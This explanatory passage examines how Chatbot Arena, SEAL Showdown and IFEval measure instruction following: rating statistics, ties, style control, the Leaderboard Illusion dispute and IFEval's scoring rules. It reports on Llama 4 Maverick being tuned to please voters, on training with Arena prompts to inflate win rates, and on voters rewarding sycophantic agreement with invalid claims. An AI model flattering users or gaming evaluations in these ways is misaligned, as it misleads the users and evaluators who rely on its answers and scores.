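The gaps also depend on who votes. In the sample that the graduate students rechecked, GPT-4 Turbo beat Llama 2 13B in 81.2% of the original votes, while the two students who checked each pair preferred it in 89.4% and 86.9%. On the rating scale, the original votes correspond to a gap of about 254 points, and the students' votes to gaps of 370 and 329. Both groups judged the same answers, so the less careful voting understated GPT-4 Turbo's lead.

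### Margins of error and shared ranks

Each rating is estimated from a limited number of votes, so it has a margin of error. Until July 2025, Arena estimated this margin by bootstrapping. Its software drew many random samples from the existing votes, fitted the ratings to each sample, and measured how much the ratings varied. Arena now calculates the margins directly with a formula, which gives nearly the same results with much less computation.

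The margins generally shrink with the square root of the number of votes, so halving one takes four times as many votes. On one category leaderboard from October 2025, LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) gave the top model 1,484 points, plus or minus 7, from 9,408 votes. On a smaller category leaderboard the next month, LMArena gave the top model 1,503 points, plus or minus 26, from 562 votes. The first model had almost 17 times as many votes, and its margin was about a quarter as wide.

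Chiang and colleagues use the margins to assign ranks. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose ranges lie entirely above its own. Several models can therefore share first place, as two did on both of those category leaderboards. The November 2026 overview gives no margins and numbers the models in order, so two models with the same 1,512 points are third and fourth. If every margin were 7 points, Gemini 4 Carbon's range would be 1,520 to 1,534 and Gemini 4 Argon's would be 1,513 to 1,527. These ranges overlap, so both models would be first under the older rule.

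A rating's margin of error reflects only chance variation in which people voted on which answers. If voters consistently prefer a lively answer to one with the number of adjectives the prompt asked for, more votes will make the rating more precise but won't make it a better measure of how well the model follows instructions.

### Ties

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that ties make up about 30–40% of votes in three public Arena datasets. Arena treats a tie as both a win and a loss, in effect half a win. The percentages in the table above are therefore expected scores, and the chance of winning outright is lower. If 35 of every 100 votes are ties, a score of 53.7% against the tenth-placed model means roughly 36 wins, 29 losses and 35 ties. Against the second-placed model, wins would exceed losses by about two.

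Counting ties this way assumes that a tie is evidence of equal ability. Tang and colleagues tested that assumption by replaying the votes in order and predicting each result from the ratings so far. When they stopped updating the ratings after ties, the predictions showed a relative improvement of 1.1% for a Bradley-Terry system and 3.0% for Elo. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so the improvement did not come from using less data.

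They then had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 prompts. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' arena ratings made little difference. The gains in prediction are small and the prompt ratings come from a single model, but together the results suggest that ties often reflect the prompt more than the models. If someone types "hello" and gets two friendly greetings, a tie is the natural vote, even when one model is far better than the other.

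Ties matter for instruction following because checkable constraints tend to be objective. When two models both write exactly three paragraphs, many voters will have no reason to prefer either, and the tie pulls the models' ratings together. A vote of "both are bad" has the same effect. A visitor may choose it because both answers wrongly contain four care tips, but the formula cannot lower both ratings for that failure, since it only compares the models with each other.

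### Votes from converted chats

Many visitors never ask for a comparison, because the site also lets them chat with one model of their choice. In March 2026 Arena began converting 10% of these direct chats into battles, in which the visitor sees answers from two randomly chosen models partway through the conversation. Arena announced on 12 May that votes from these battles, including those collected since March, would count towards the leaderboards.

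The new votes probably come closer to ordinary use, because the visitor was already working on something and the conversation provides context. Arena reports that these prompts are longer and harder than usual, and more often involve coding or instruction following. But voters also showed two new biases. They favored the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation.

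Arena corrects for both by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry formula, much as AlpacaEval does for length. In simplified form, the chance that the left-hand model A beats B becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\xi_A-\xi_B+\beta d+\gamma s)}}$$

Here $d$ is 1 for a converted chat and 0 for an ordinary battle, so $\beta$ measures the advantage of being on the left in a converted chat. The value of $s$ is 1 if only A comes from the same company as the earlier model, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma$ measures the advantage of coming from that company. The software estimates $\beta$ and $\gamma$ together with the strengths, but the published ratings use only the strengths.

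Correcting for position is easy to defend because the side of the screen has nothing to do with quality. The company effect is harder to interpret because it may reflect real preferences. Someone who chose to chat with a Claude model may prefer the way Claude models write, and a model from the same family may continue the conversation more smoothly. Such preferences are specific to that visitor or conversation, so it makes sense to remove them from a general ranking. But the correction is an average, so it will be too large for some companies and too small for others.

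Converted chats produce no ties. Visitors who have no preference can skip the vote, and Arena leaves those cases out. In the earlier example of 36 wins, 29 losses and 35 ties, if everyone who would have chosen a tie skipped instead, the stronger model would win about 56% of the remaining votes, and the gap would be 40 points instead of 26. As the share of converted chats grows, the gaps on the leaderboard could therefore widen even if the models and voters stayed the same.

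### The instruction-following category

Besides the overall ranking, Arena publishes rankings for particular kinds of prompts, one of which is instruction following. The name suggests a measure of how well models comply, but the category is a selection of prompts. Arena's *Definitions, Methods, and Insights* gives the checklist that defines it:

- clear instructions that the model can act on
- specific requirements for the format or structure of the response
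- unusual or challenging aspects that test whether a model follows directions precisely

A language model decides whether each prompt satisfies enough of the checklist. Arena then fits the ratings as usual, using only the votes on the selected prompts. No person or model checks whether the answers met the requirements.

The dog prompt belongs in this category, so the visitor's vote for Answer B raises the instruction-following rating of B's model, even though B misses two of the four constraints.

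The selection of prompts is also imperfect. To build a classifier, Arena has a strong model label a few thousand battles and then looks for a cheaper model that gives similar labels. In Arena's reported results for creative writing, the cheaper model, Llama 3.1 70B, found 96.6% of the prompts that the reference labels marked as creative, but only 66.7% of the prompts it selected had that label. The error rate for instruction following may differ.

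In 2024 Arena compared its category rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, and the instruction-following ranking was the closest to the overall one. Three things could explain this more simply than the idea that following instructions is what makes a model do well on Arena. The overall ranking includes the votes from the instruction-following category, so the two rankings share some data. Detailed instructions also appear in requests of every kind, from code to poetry, so the category resembles Arena as a whole more than a narrow category such as math does. Finally, the same people vote in both. If they reward clear, well-presented answers on every kind of prompt, the rankings will agree regardless of how often the answers break constraints.

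All the correlations in that analysis were fairly high, and Arena describes the differences between categories as small, so the category ranking usually adds little to the overall one for someone choosing a model. One exception is Yi-Lightning, a Chinese model from 2024, which did well on complex prompts but was weaker than other top models on basic instructions. It did better when the instructions had a creative element. Perhaps it complied more often on those prompts, or perhaps voters cared less about compliance when the writing was good, but only checking the answers could show which.

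The November 2026 ratings quoted above come from text prompts of all kinds, so they do not show which model leads on instruction following, even as Arena defines it.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

All of this assumes that each model gets one fair test. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that large companies were getting many tests. The paper covers 243 models and about two million battles. Several of its authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and others worked at universities and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. They disclose that they began the study after Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's models less often than rival models.

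Singh and colleagues object mainly to private testing. Arena lets developers test unreleased models under false names. The researchers collected random battles between January and March 2025 and found 27 private variants from Meta, all tested shortly before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories. Arena publishes scores only for models that become publicly available, so a company can test many variants and release the one with the best score without disclosing the others.

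Choosing the best of several scores produces a flattering number even when all the variants are equally good. Each measured rating $\hat\beta_k$ contains some luck, and the highest of $N$ ratings is likely to be one with good luck. On average, therefore,

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(\hat\beta_1,\dots,\hat\beta_N)] > \mathbb{E}[\hat\beta_k]$$

If the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of 10 will be about 1.5$\sigma$ above the average, the best of 20 about 1.9$\sigma$ and the best of 50 about 2.2$\sigma$. So the advantage depends mostly on how spread out the scores are.

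Singh and colleagues simulated this for models with an average rating of 1,200, but they report two results that are hard to reconcile. In their summary of the findings, 10 variants raise the best score by about 100 points, while in the detailed account, 20 variants raise it by about 50. The first result would require the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second about 27.

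In its reply, Arena objected that the simulation's spread was arbitrary and unrelated to real Arena data. It estimated the true effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. The objection is sound, and a rough check against the published margins suggests that 11 points is plausible. A margin of 7 points on 9,408 votes implies about 12 points on 3,000. If that is a 95% margin, the standard deviation is about 6, and the highest-rated of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high.

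This calculation covers only luck, but the variants also differ in how well they suit Arena's voters. A company that picks the most popular of 27 variants keeps that advantage however many new votes come in. Arena sees this as a benefit, because the site is helping developers find their best model. Users benefit too if the variant is popular because it follows instructions better. But a variant that is merely more charming also gets a higher rating, and it doesn't help users who need exactly three care tips. The public may also get a different variant from the one on the leaderboard, as happened with Llama 4.

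Singh and colleagues also tried private testing themselves. They submitted the same Cohere model, Aya Vision 8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena correctly replied that the margins overlapped. Each was around 20 points, so a difference of 17 is ordinary noise. The test does not suggest that Arena scored either copy wrongly, but it does support the argument about selection, because a company that published only the second score would have gained 17 points, or four places, without improving its model.

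A second test used two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both of which Cohere had considered good enough to release. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Their margins of error also overlap slightly, but the 38-point difference is a little more than twice its standard error, so some of it is probably real and would remain after new votes.

Against weak opponents, an extra 11 points would change a model's expected result by less than two percentage points. But the same gain can move a model up several places at the top of a crowded leaderboard. In November 2026, it would have lifted the tenth-placed model to 1,512, level with the third and fourth.

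### Unequal access to battles and prompts

Arena also shows some companies' models far more often than others'. Singh and colleagues found that a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for the startup Reka. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

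Appearing more often narrows the margin of error of a model's rating but does not raise the rating by itself, and the fit gives frequent pairs less weight. Developers who run their own models have a more serious advantage, because they see every prompt that Arena sends them and can train on those prompts. Arena's prompts repeat often enough for this to help, with 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appearing again word for word in January 2025.

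To measure the possible benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data and compared them with Llama 3.1 8B on the Arena-Hard-Auto prompts. MMLU, the knowledge test in the last column, consists of multiple-choice questions.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard-Auto prompts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
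| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the knowledge score fell slightly. Arena reasonably pointed out that a model judge had picked the winners on a fixed set of 500 prompts, so the result is weak evidence of how much a rating from human voters would rise. The experiment still shows that a model can become much better at Arena's kind of prompt without gaining knowledge. It did not measure whether the model also became better at meeting constraints.

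One dispute is about what counts as an open model. Arena accused the paper of giving open models only 8.8% of the leaderboard, when Arena put the correct figure at 40.9%. The lower number counts only fully open-source models. In the published paper, these have 8.9% of the data, and models with downloadable weights but more restrictive licenses have another 29.7%. The two groups together have 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

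Finally, Singh and colleagues criticized how Arena retires models. Arena's code listed 47 models as retired, but they counted 205 that had almost stopped appearing. This can distort the ratings because the prompts change over time. The share of English prompts fell from over 80% to nearly 50% between April 2023 and January 2025, and a model that left early keeps a rating from the older mix. In a simulation with four invented models, retiring one halfway through changed the final order of all four. These models had very uneven abilities, with one beating another 90% of the time on one kind of task and 20% on the other, so real effects are probably smaller. The retirement rates also differed less than the paper's tone suggests, at 80% for proprietary models and 88% to 89% for the two kinds of open model.

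### What Arena changed

Arena rejected the charge that its rules were secret or favored certain companies. It replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for, and that Cohere itself had tested nine since the start of 2025. Even under the same rule, however, a company with dozens of variants to choose from benefits more than a university group with one.

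Since September 2025, Arena has marked a model's score as "preliminary" if the model was tested anonymously before its release. It removes the mark once enough new votes have arrived. This deals with luck, the part of the problem that Arena had estimated at 11 points. Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every score, including those of abandoned variants, and to limit private testing, for example to three variants at a time. Publishing every score would let readers see how many attempts lay behind a high rating.

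Arena also has a financial reason to keep large developers happy. It began as a university project but is now a company that sells evaluations to businesses, including some whose models it ranks. In its changelog, it now explains scoring changes to "the community and our customers". None of the evidence in this dispute shows that paying customers get better ratings, but Arena's financial interest makes open data and published rules more important than they were when the site was a research project.

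### A different kind of arena

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, opened a rival arena called SEAL Showdown in September 2025. Like Arena, it turns people's choices between two models' answers into ratings, but it differs mainly in who votes. Arena is open to anyone, and Chiang and colleagues expected its users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying out new models. Scale uses its own network of contributors, whose backgrounds it knows, so it can publish separate rankings by country, language or profession.

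Knowing voters' professions helps a hospital find out which model medical staff prefer, something it can't learn directly from anonymous votes. But the ranking then depends on whom Scale recruits, and Scale too does business with the companies it ranks. A voter's profession also doesn't show whether the winning answer met the constraints.

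## What voters reward besides compliance

Voters on both arenas favor long answers. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), a model won 67% of comparisons when its answer was 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) longer than its opponent's, and only 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Voters also leaned toward answers that took longer to load, and Scale AI suspects they saw the wait as a sign of careful thought.

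An ordinary Bradley-Terry rating reflects everything voters reward, including length, so a model can gain points by writing more. Arena's main remedy is style control, which estimates the effect of length and formatting separately from each model's strength.

### How style control works

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the method with four features of each answer: its length in tokens, and how many headers, bold passages and lists it has. For each feature $f$, Arena's software compares answers A and B:

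$$z = \text{normalize}\left(\frac{f_A-f_B}{f_A+f_B}\right)$$

Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Twenty extra tokens count as 0.33 (20/60) when the other answer has 20 tokens, but only 0.02 (20/1,020) when it has 500. AlpacaEval's length correction starts from the plain difference instead. After dividing, LMSYS normalizes the four features to a common scale so that it can compare their effects.

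The four results go into the Bradley-Terry formula next to the models' strengths:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\xi_A-\xi_B+\gamma_1 z_1+\gamma_2 z_2+\gamma_3 z_3+\gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

The software estimates the style coefficients $\gamma$ together with the strengths $\xi$, as it does the position and company effects in converted chats. If long answers keep beating short ones from equally strong models, the length coefficient grows, and the software attributes those wins to length rather than to model strength.

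LMSYS fitted the formula with all four features, with formatting only and with length only:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length clearly has the largest effect. If normalizing means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival has a 56% chance of winning when the two models are equally strong. That is equivalent to a lead of about 43 rating points, compared with about 4 for the same advantage in headers.

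Lists seem to matter much more when the formula leaves out length. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so a formula without length attributes to lists the wins that length explains better.

### Which models rose and fell

Style control changed the August 2024 leaderboard considerably. The table shows some of the models LMSYS singled out, along with their ranks on hard prompts, a category of more demanding requests.

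| Model | Original rank | Length only | Formatting only | All four | Hard prompts, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 → 13 |

GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small, cheap models, had shared sixth place with much larger models, but both fell behind them. LMSYS also wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its overall rank did not change and it gained only one place on hard prompts.

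Length has the largest coefficient, but formatting moved Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o mini further than length did. A coefficient measures how much a typical difference sways a vote. How far a model moves also depends on how much its answers differ from its rivals', so a model with very plain or very heavy formatting can move far even when the coefficient is small.

Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. In August 2025, it switched the search default to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model because style affected search votes differently. The results in *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) fit that decision. Across about 12,000 votes on models that can search the web, length affected votes less than half as much for requests for a single fact as it did overall.

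### Tone and emojis

In April 2025, Arena tested whether tone also affects votes. It had Gemini 2.0 Flash sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and added the tones and the number of emojis to the regression. With these controls, Grok 3 and the version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on the site at the time dropped in the ranking, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

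Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Answer A's "Dogs are domestic animals" is neutral, which puts it at a disadvantage. A positive tone still helped when Arena left formatting out of the regression.

Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, by 54% to 46%. Arena attributes this to users who type requests such as "Roast me" and prefer a model that does it to one that stays polite. Following such a request requires a harsh tone, so correcting for the effect of tone would also remove some of the effect of following instructions.

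Arena planned to add sentiment control to every category. Its public dataset of past leaderboards has versions with and without style control, but none labeled as controlling for sentiment.

### When style comes with substance

LMSYS and Arena both warn that these analyses are observational. Nobody randomly made some answers longer and left others alone, so the regression can't separate a preference for length from a preference for something that came with it. In LMSYS's example, a model that writes out its steps on a reasoning problem produces a longer and often more accurate answer, and style control may then attribute a win for accuracy to length.

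The formula partly deals with this problem because it includes each model's strength, so it can allow for the possibility that better models write more. It doesn't correct for variation within a model, whose longer answers may also be its better ones. LMSYS said it wanted to run randomized trials to measure the effect of length properly.

Style alone also predicts votes only modestly. Liu (2026), in a blog post on about 98,000 Arena votes, tried to predict the winners from 11 features such as word count and bold text, ignoring what the answers meant. Given a random winning case and a random losing case, the method ranked them correctly 65.6% of the time, versus 50% for guessing. Among closely matched models, the figure fell to 58.5% and word count mattered much less, so some of the apparent preference for length probably came from stronger models writing longer answers.

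### When the user asked for the style

Like AlpacaEval's length correction, style control takes no account of whether the user asked for a particular length or format. To see the effect on a single vote, suppose Answer A to the dog prompt has 150 tokens and Answer B has 300, that the two models are equally strong, and that this difference in length is one standard deviation. With the coefficient of 0.249, the formula expects B to win 56.2% of the time instead of 50%. (B's fourth care tip also makes its list longer, but that adds almost nothing.)

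A vote changes the ratings in proportion to 1 minus the probability the formula gave that outcome. For a win by B, this is 1 − 0.562 = 0.438 with style control, compared with 0.5 without it. The visitor's vote for B therefore raises its model's rating about 12% less than it would without style control, and a vote for A would have raised A's model's rating about 12% more.

Style control helps the more compliant answer here only because that answer is shorter. The formula does not measure adjectives, and it counts the fourth care tip, which breaks a constraint, only as a slightly longer list.

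If the prompt asks for at least 250 tokens, a 300-token answer complies and a 150-token answer doesn't, but the numbers in the formula stay the same. A vote for the compliant answer therefore counts 12% less, and a vote for the noncompliant one counts 12% more. Requests for headers or bold text cause the same problem on a smaller scale.

The errors may partly cancel out. A model that follows length instructions gains from style control when users ask for short answers and loses when they ask for long ones, so the net effect depends on the mix of requests. The errors are probably most concerning in the instruction-following category, because its checklist selects prompts with specific requirements for format or structure, where length and formatting are most likely to be part of the instruction.

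The uncorrected ranking measures compliance no better, since it rewards length whether or not the user asked for it. Fixing this would require adding a term for what the user requested to the ranking's statistical model, or checking the answers directly.

### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known case of a model tuned to please voters is Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025. Meta advertised an LMArena score of 1,417, second to Gemini 2.5 Pro. As the software developer Simon Willison noted in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, the score belonged to what Meta's announcement called an "experimental chat version". The public could download a different model.

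LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles and adding the released version to the site. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that in these battles the experimental version wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons.

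The released version entered Arena's text leaderboard at 32nd. By 22 November 2026 it had fallen to 260th of 427, though presumably much of that drop was due to the many newer models. Scale AI's voters also ranked it low, in a tie for 12th among the 13 models on that company's first leaderboard.

Style control would have given only a weak warning, since it moved the experimental version from second to fifth, still far above the released version's rank. The experimental version must have pleased voters in ways that token and header counts don't measure, and its fall under sentiment control suggests that tone was one of them. It may also have given better answers.

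Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, said the uneven quality users reported was due to services still adjusting their setups, and he denied that Meta had trained on test sets. Neither point explains why Meta advertised the score of a different version.

Arena has since tightened its rules. Under the April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a developer that wants a score before a model's public release must confirm in writing that the tested version is identical to the one it will release. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released version. This protects users from getting a different model from the one on the leaderboard, but a company can still tune a model for voters and release that version to everyone.

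### Do careful readers agree with voters?

If votes mostly reflect the quality of the answers, experts who study the same answers should usually choose the same winners as the voters. Chiang and colleagues found that their graduate students agreed with the voters 73% to 83% of the time. For Search Arena, Miroyan and colleagues had three experts review 100 votes and found 68% agreement after leaving out ties, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

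The lower figure doesn't prove that search voters were more careless. The graduate students compared GPT-4 Turbo with two weaker models, which probably made many choices easy. The 68% also comes from 100 votes, so its margin of error is at least 9 points.

Miroyan and colleagues reasonably argue that some disagreement between voters and experts is legitimate. A voter who rejects a thorough answer may have wanted a quick one, and an expert could not know this.

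Miroyan and colleagues also found that voters preferred answers that cited more sources, a preference that is harder to defend as a matter of taste. They then used a language model to check, in about 800 conversations, whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. Voters apparently rewarded the two almost equally, perhaps because telling them apart requires reading the cited page.

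Checking a constraint, such as a set number of adjectives, takes effort, but no published study appears to have tested directly whether arena voters notice when an answer breaks one. A fairly simple test would be to take public votes on prompts with a countable constraint, keep the cases where exactly one answer met it, and measure how often that answer won. Researchers would still have to allow for other differences between the answers, but even a raw percentage would be more informative than the current evidence.

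### The reasons behind the votes

Chatbot Arena doesn't ask voters for their reasons. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) studied 18,319 of its votes in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, using GPT-4o to infer the reasons from the prompt and the two answers. They grouped the inferred reasons into 21 categories, and most votes fell into two of them.

| Inferred reason | Share of votes |
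|---|---|
| Clarity | 48.2% |
| Thoroughness | 39.2% |
| Accuracy | 28.5% |
| Conciseness | 15.3% |
| Relevance | 15.1% |
| Engagement | 11.2% |
| Innovation | 5.2% |

"Follows instructions" is one of the 21 categories but not among the seven most common, so it can explain at most about 5% of the votes. It was most distinctive of business prompts.

That figure probably understates how much compliance matters. Compliance can't decide a vote when the prompt states no constraints, as is often the case, or when both answers meet them. An answer that ignored the instruction might also count as irrelevant or inaccurate. The reasons themselves are GPT-4o's guesses. When 50 people were asked to explain the votes on some of the same comparisons, they chose GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time. The guesses are therefore plausible, but the voters may have had other reasons.

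Voters' reasons affect which model looks best. When Vodrahalli and colleagues rated models using only the votes about conciseness, GPT-3.5 came first and GPT-4, which ranked first overall, came third. PaLM 2 fell from sixth to 14th. The overall ranking could therefore mislead someone who wants short answers.

Evaluators can also tell people what to reward. Under the annotation guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset of human comparisons, annotators should mark an answer as "much better" if it follows all the instructions and the other does not. By that rule, they should rate Answer A much better than B. But they can give the same rating for major differences in readability and formatting, so even these judgments mix compliance with presentation.

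### Agreement with the user

Voters might also reward a model for agreeing with them. Researchers call undeserved agreement sycophancy. A sycophantic response can meet every stated constraint, although most users presumably want to know when they are mistaken.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much answers agreed with users' claims in three datasets of human preferences. A language model rated each answer on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing it, and also judged whether the claim was valid. In a validation test, its judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched those of most human annotators in 92% of cases.

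In the 12,759 Chatbot Arena examples, the winning answer was more agreeable than the losing one in 28.4% of cases, less agreeable in 19.8%, and equally agreeable in 51.8%. The 8.6-point gap between the first two figures was slightly smaller than the 10.6-point gap in HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected from paid workers. In Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries to study differences in values, the gap was 1.5 points.

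Much of this preference for agreement is harmless, since a model should agree with a user who is right. In the Arena data, the gap in favor of agreement was 14.2 points for valid factual claims. The gap for invalid claims about morality or relationships is worrying. It was 23.4 points in the Arena data, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Arena voters also favored agreement more when the stakes were high (16.3 points) than when they were low (7.8).

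The study reports results for any group with more than 100 examples. In a group near that size, a gap would have a margin of error of 13 points or more, so the 23.4-point gap may be imprecise, but it is probably above zero. Across all the Arena examples, winning answers were only slightly more likely than losing ones to agree inappropriately, so sycophancy can't explain much of the overall ranking.

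Liu's blog analysis found no significant link between a simple sycophancy score and winning. This is compatible with the findings on agreement with false claims, because the score measures flattering language.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions and the setting explain some of the differences between the datasets. An Arena voter picks a favorite, while someone in a study about values may think harder about whether the answer is right. The datasets also contain different claims and models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions.

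### One ranking for everyone

An arena rating averages the preferences of people who may want different things. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) tests how well that average represents individuals. It ranks 20 models separately for each of 115 frequent Chatbot Arena users, then uses Spearman's rank correlation to compare each user's ranking with the overall one.

The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings but only 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry model, where 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model.

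There is too little data from each user to support that conclusion. Users wrote an average of 59 different prompts each, and every vote compares two of the 20 models, so a typical model appeared in about six of each user's votes. A model that a user would prefer 60% of the time in the long run would still win three or fewer of six votes about 46% of the time. Even a user whose tastes exactly matched the average would therefore often produce a ranking very different from the average one.

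The gap between 0.43 and 0.04 is another warning sign, because both figures come from the same votes. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Elo smooths each person's ranking toward the overall one. But each user's Elo ratings start equal and change only with that user's votes, so they can resemble the overall ranking only if those votes agree with it.

A more likely explanation is that the Bradley-Terry model is unstable with so little data. If a language model has won its only two battles, for example, raising its rating always makes the formula fit those votes better, however high the rating already is. A few lucky wins can therefore put a mediocre model at the top of someone's ranking.

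Gârbacea and colleagues also tried to predict each person's ratings from the topics and style of their prompts. For 18 users left out of the training data, the error was 35% lower for Elo and 12% lower for Bradley-Terry than when predicting the average for everyone. This is some evidence that users' tastes really differ. However, the researchers chose the design of their prediction models by testing alternatives on the same 18 users, so the improvement looks larger than it would be for new users.

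Voters surely differ in taste. To measure how much, researchers could split each voter's votes in half and rank the models from each half. If a voter's two rankings agree with each other no better than they agree with other voters' rankings, the apparent differences in taste are mostly noise.

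## Fixed suites checked by programs

IFEval and IFBench, two widely used fixed suites, measure how often a model meets the constraints in a prompt, which votes and judges' verdicts do not show. Both suites use verifiers, short programs that each check one constraint.

### How IFEval works

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, introduced IFEval to avoid two problems. Human annotators are slow, expensive and inconsistent, and a model judge's mistakes carry over into the scores. The team, mostly at Google, chose 25 types of constraint and wrote a verifier for each. The types include:

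- using a keyword a set number of times, or not at all
- writing at least, around or at most a given number of words
- giving an exact number of bullet points
- putting a title in double angle brackets
- writing everything in lowercase
- using no commas

The suite has 541 prompts. The team started with simple requests, such as "write an essay", and added one to three random constraints to each. They used a language model to help remove illogical combinations, such as five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words, and to rephrase the remaining prompts so that a tested model couldn't score well just by handling one phrasing. They then checked and edited every prompt by hand.

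In one prompt, the model is asked who built the first artificial ice rink and told to answer in fewer than 487 words. A correct answer needs about a dozen words, so almost any reply passes, including one that names the wrong person. Few users would set such a limit, but a program can check it without error.

The team also worded some constraints so that a program could check them easily. One type requires the model to separate paragraphs with a line of three asterisks. The dog prompt has no such rule, so a program that counted every block of text between blank lines would treat the bulleted list as a fourth paragraph and wrongly fail Answer A.

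### Four accuracy scores

Zhou and colleagues report four scores for each model. Let $v_{ik}$ be 1 if the answer to prompt $i$ meets constraint $k$, and 0 if it doesn't. For $P$ prompts, where prompt $i$ has $n_i$ constraints,

$$\text{prompt-level accuracy} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\prod_{k=1}^{n_i} v_{ik} \qquad\qquad \text{instruction-level accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{P}\sum_{k=1}^{n_i} v_{ik}}{\sum_{i=1}^{P} n_i}$$

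The product is 1 only when an answer meets every constraint, so prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts with a fully compliant answer. IFEval calls a constraint an "instruction", so instruction-level accuracy is the share of all constraints met. If a model meets the only constraint in one prompt and two of the three in another, its prompt-level accuracy is 50% (one of two prompts) and its instruction-level accuracy is 75% (three of four constraints).

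Each of these has a strict and a loose version. Strict scoring checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it, which can be unfair. If a prompt asks for an email that ends "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the last sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark bold text stop a simple text match from finding the phrase. A polite opening line such as "Sure, here it is:" can cause similar trouble. Loose scoring therefore checks eight versions of each answer $y_i$ and accepts a constraint if any version meets it:

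$$v^{\text{loose}}_{ik} = \max_{t=1,\dots,8} v_{ik}\big(\text{version}_t(y_i)\big)$$

The eight versions are the original and every combination of three changes: removing the asterisks, removing the first line and removing the last line.

Zhou and colleagues warn that loose scoring also passes some answers that should fail. Suppose a prompt asks for a title and at most 50 words, and the answer has a two-word title on its first line followed by 50 words. The full answer is too long, and removing the first line removes the title. Loose scoring checks each constraint separately, so it counts both as met even though no single version of the answer meets both.

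The first published results show how far the four scores can differ for the same answers:

| Model (2023) | Prompt-level, strict | Instruction-level, strict | Prompt-level, loose | Instruction-level, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.9% | 83.6% | 79.3% | 85.4% |
| PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model | 43.1% | 55.8% | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Developers differ in which of the four accuracy scores they report. According to *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, the teams behind DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 use strict prompt-level accuracy, the hardest of the four. Liquid AI reports the average of all four in its description of a small model on Ollama, a site for downloading models. Averaging would raise GPT-4's score from 76.9% to 81.3% and PaLM 2 S's by about 8 points for the same answers.

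### Scoring the dog answers

Suppose the dog prompt were the only prompt in a test, each of its four constraints had a verifier, and each care tip took up one line.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level, strict | 1 | 0 |
| Instruction-level, strict | 4/4 | 2/4 |
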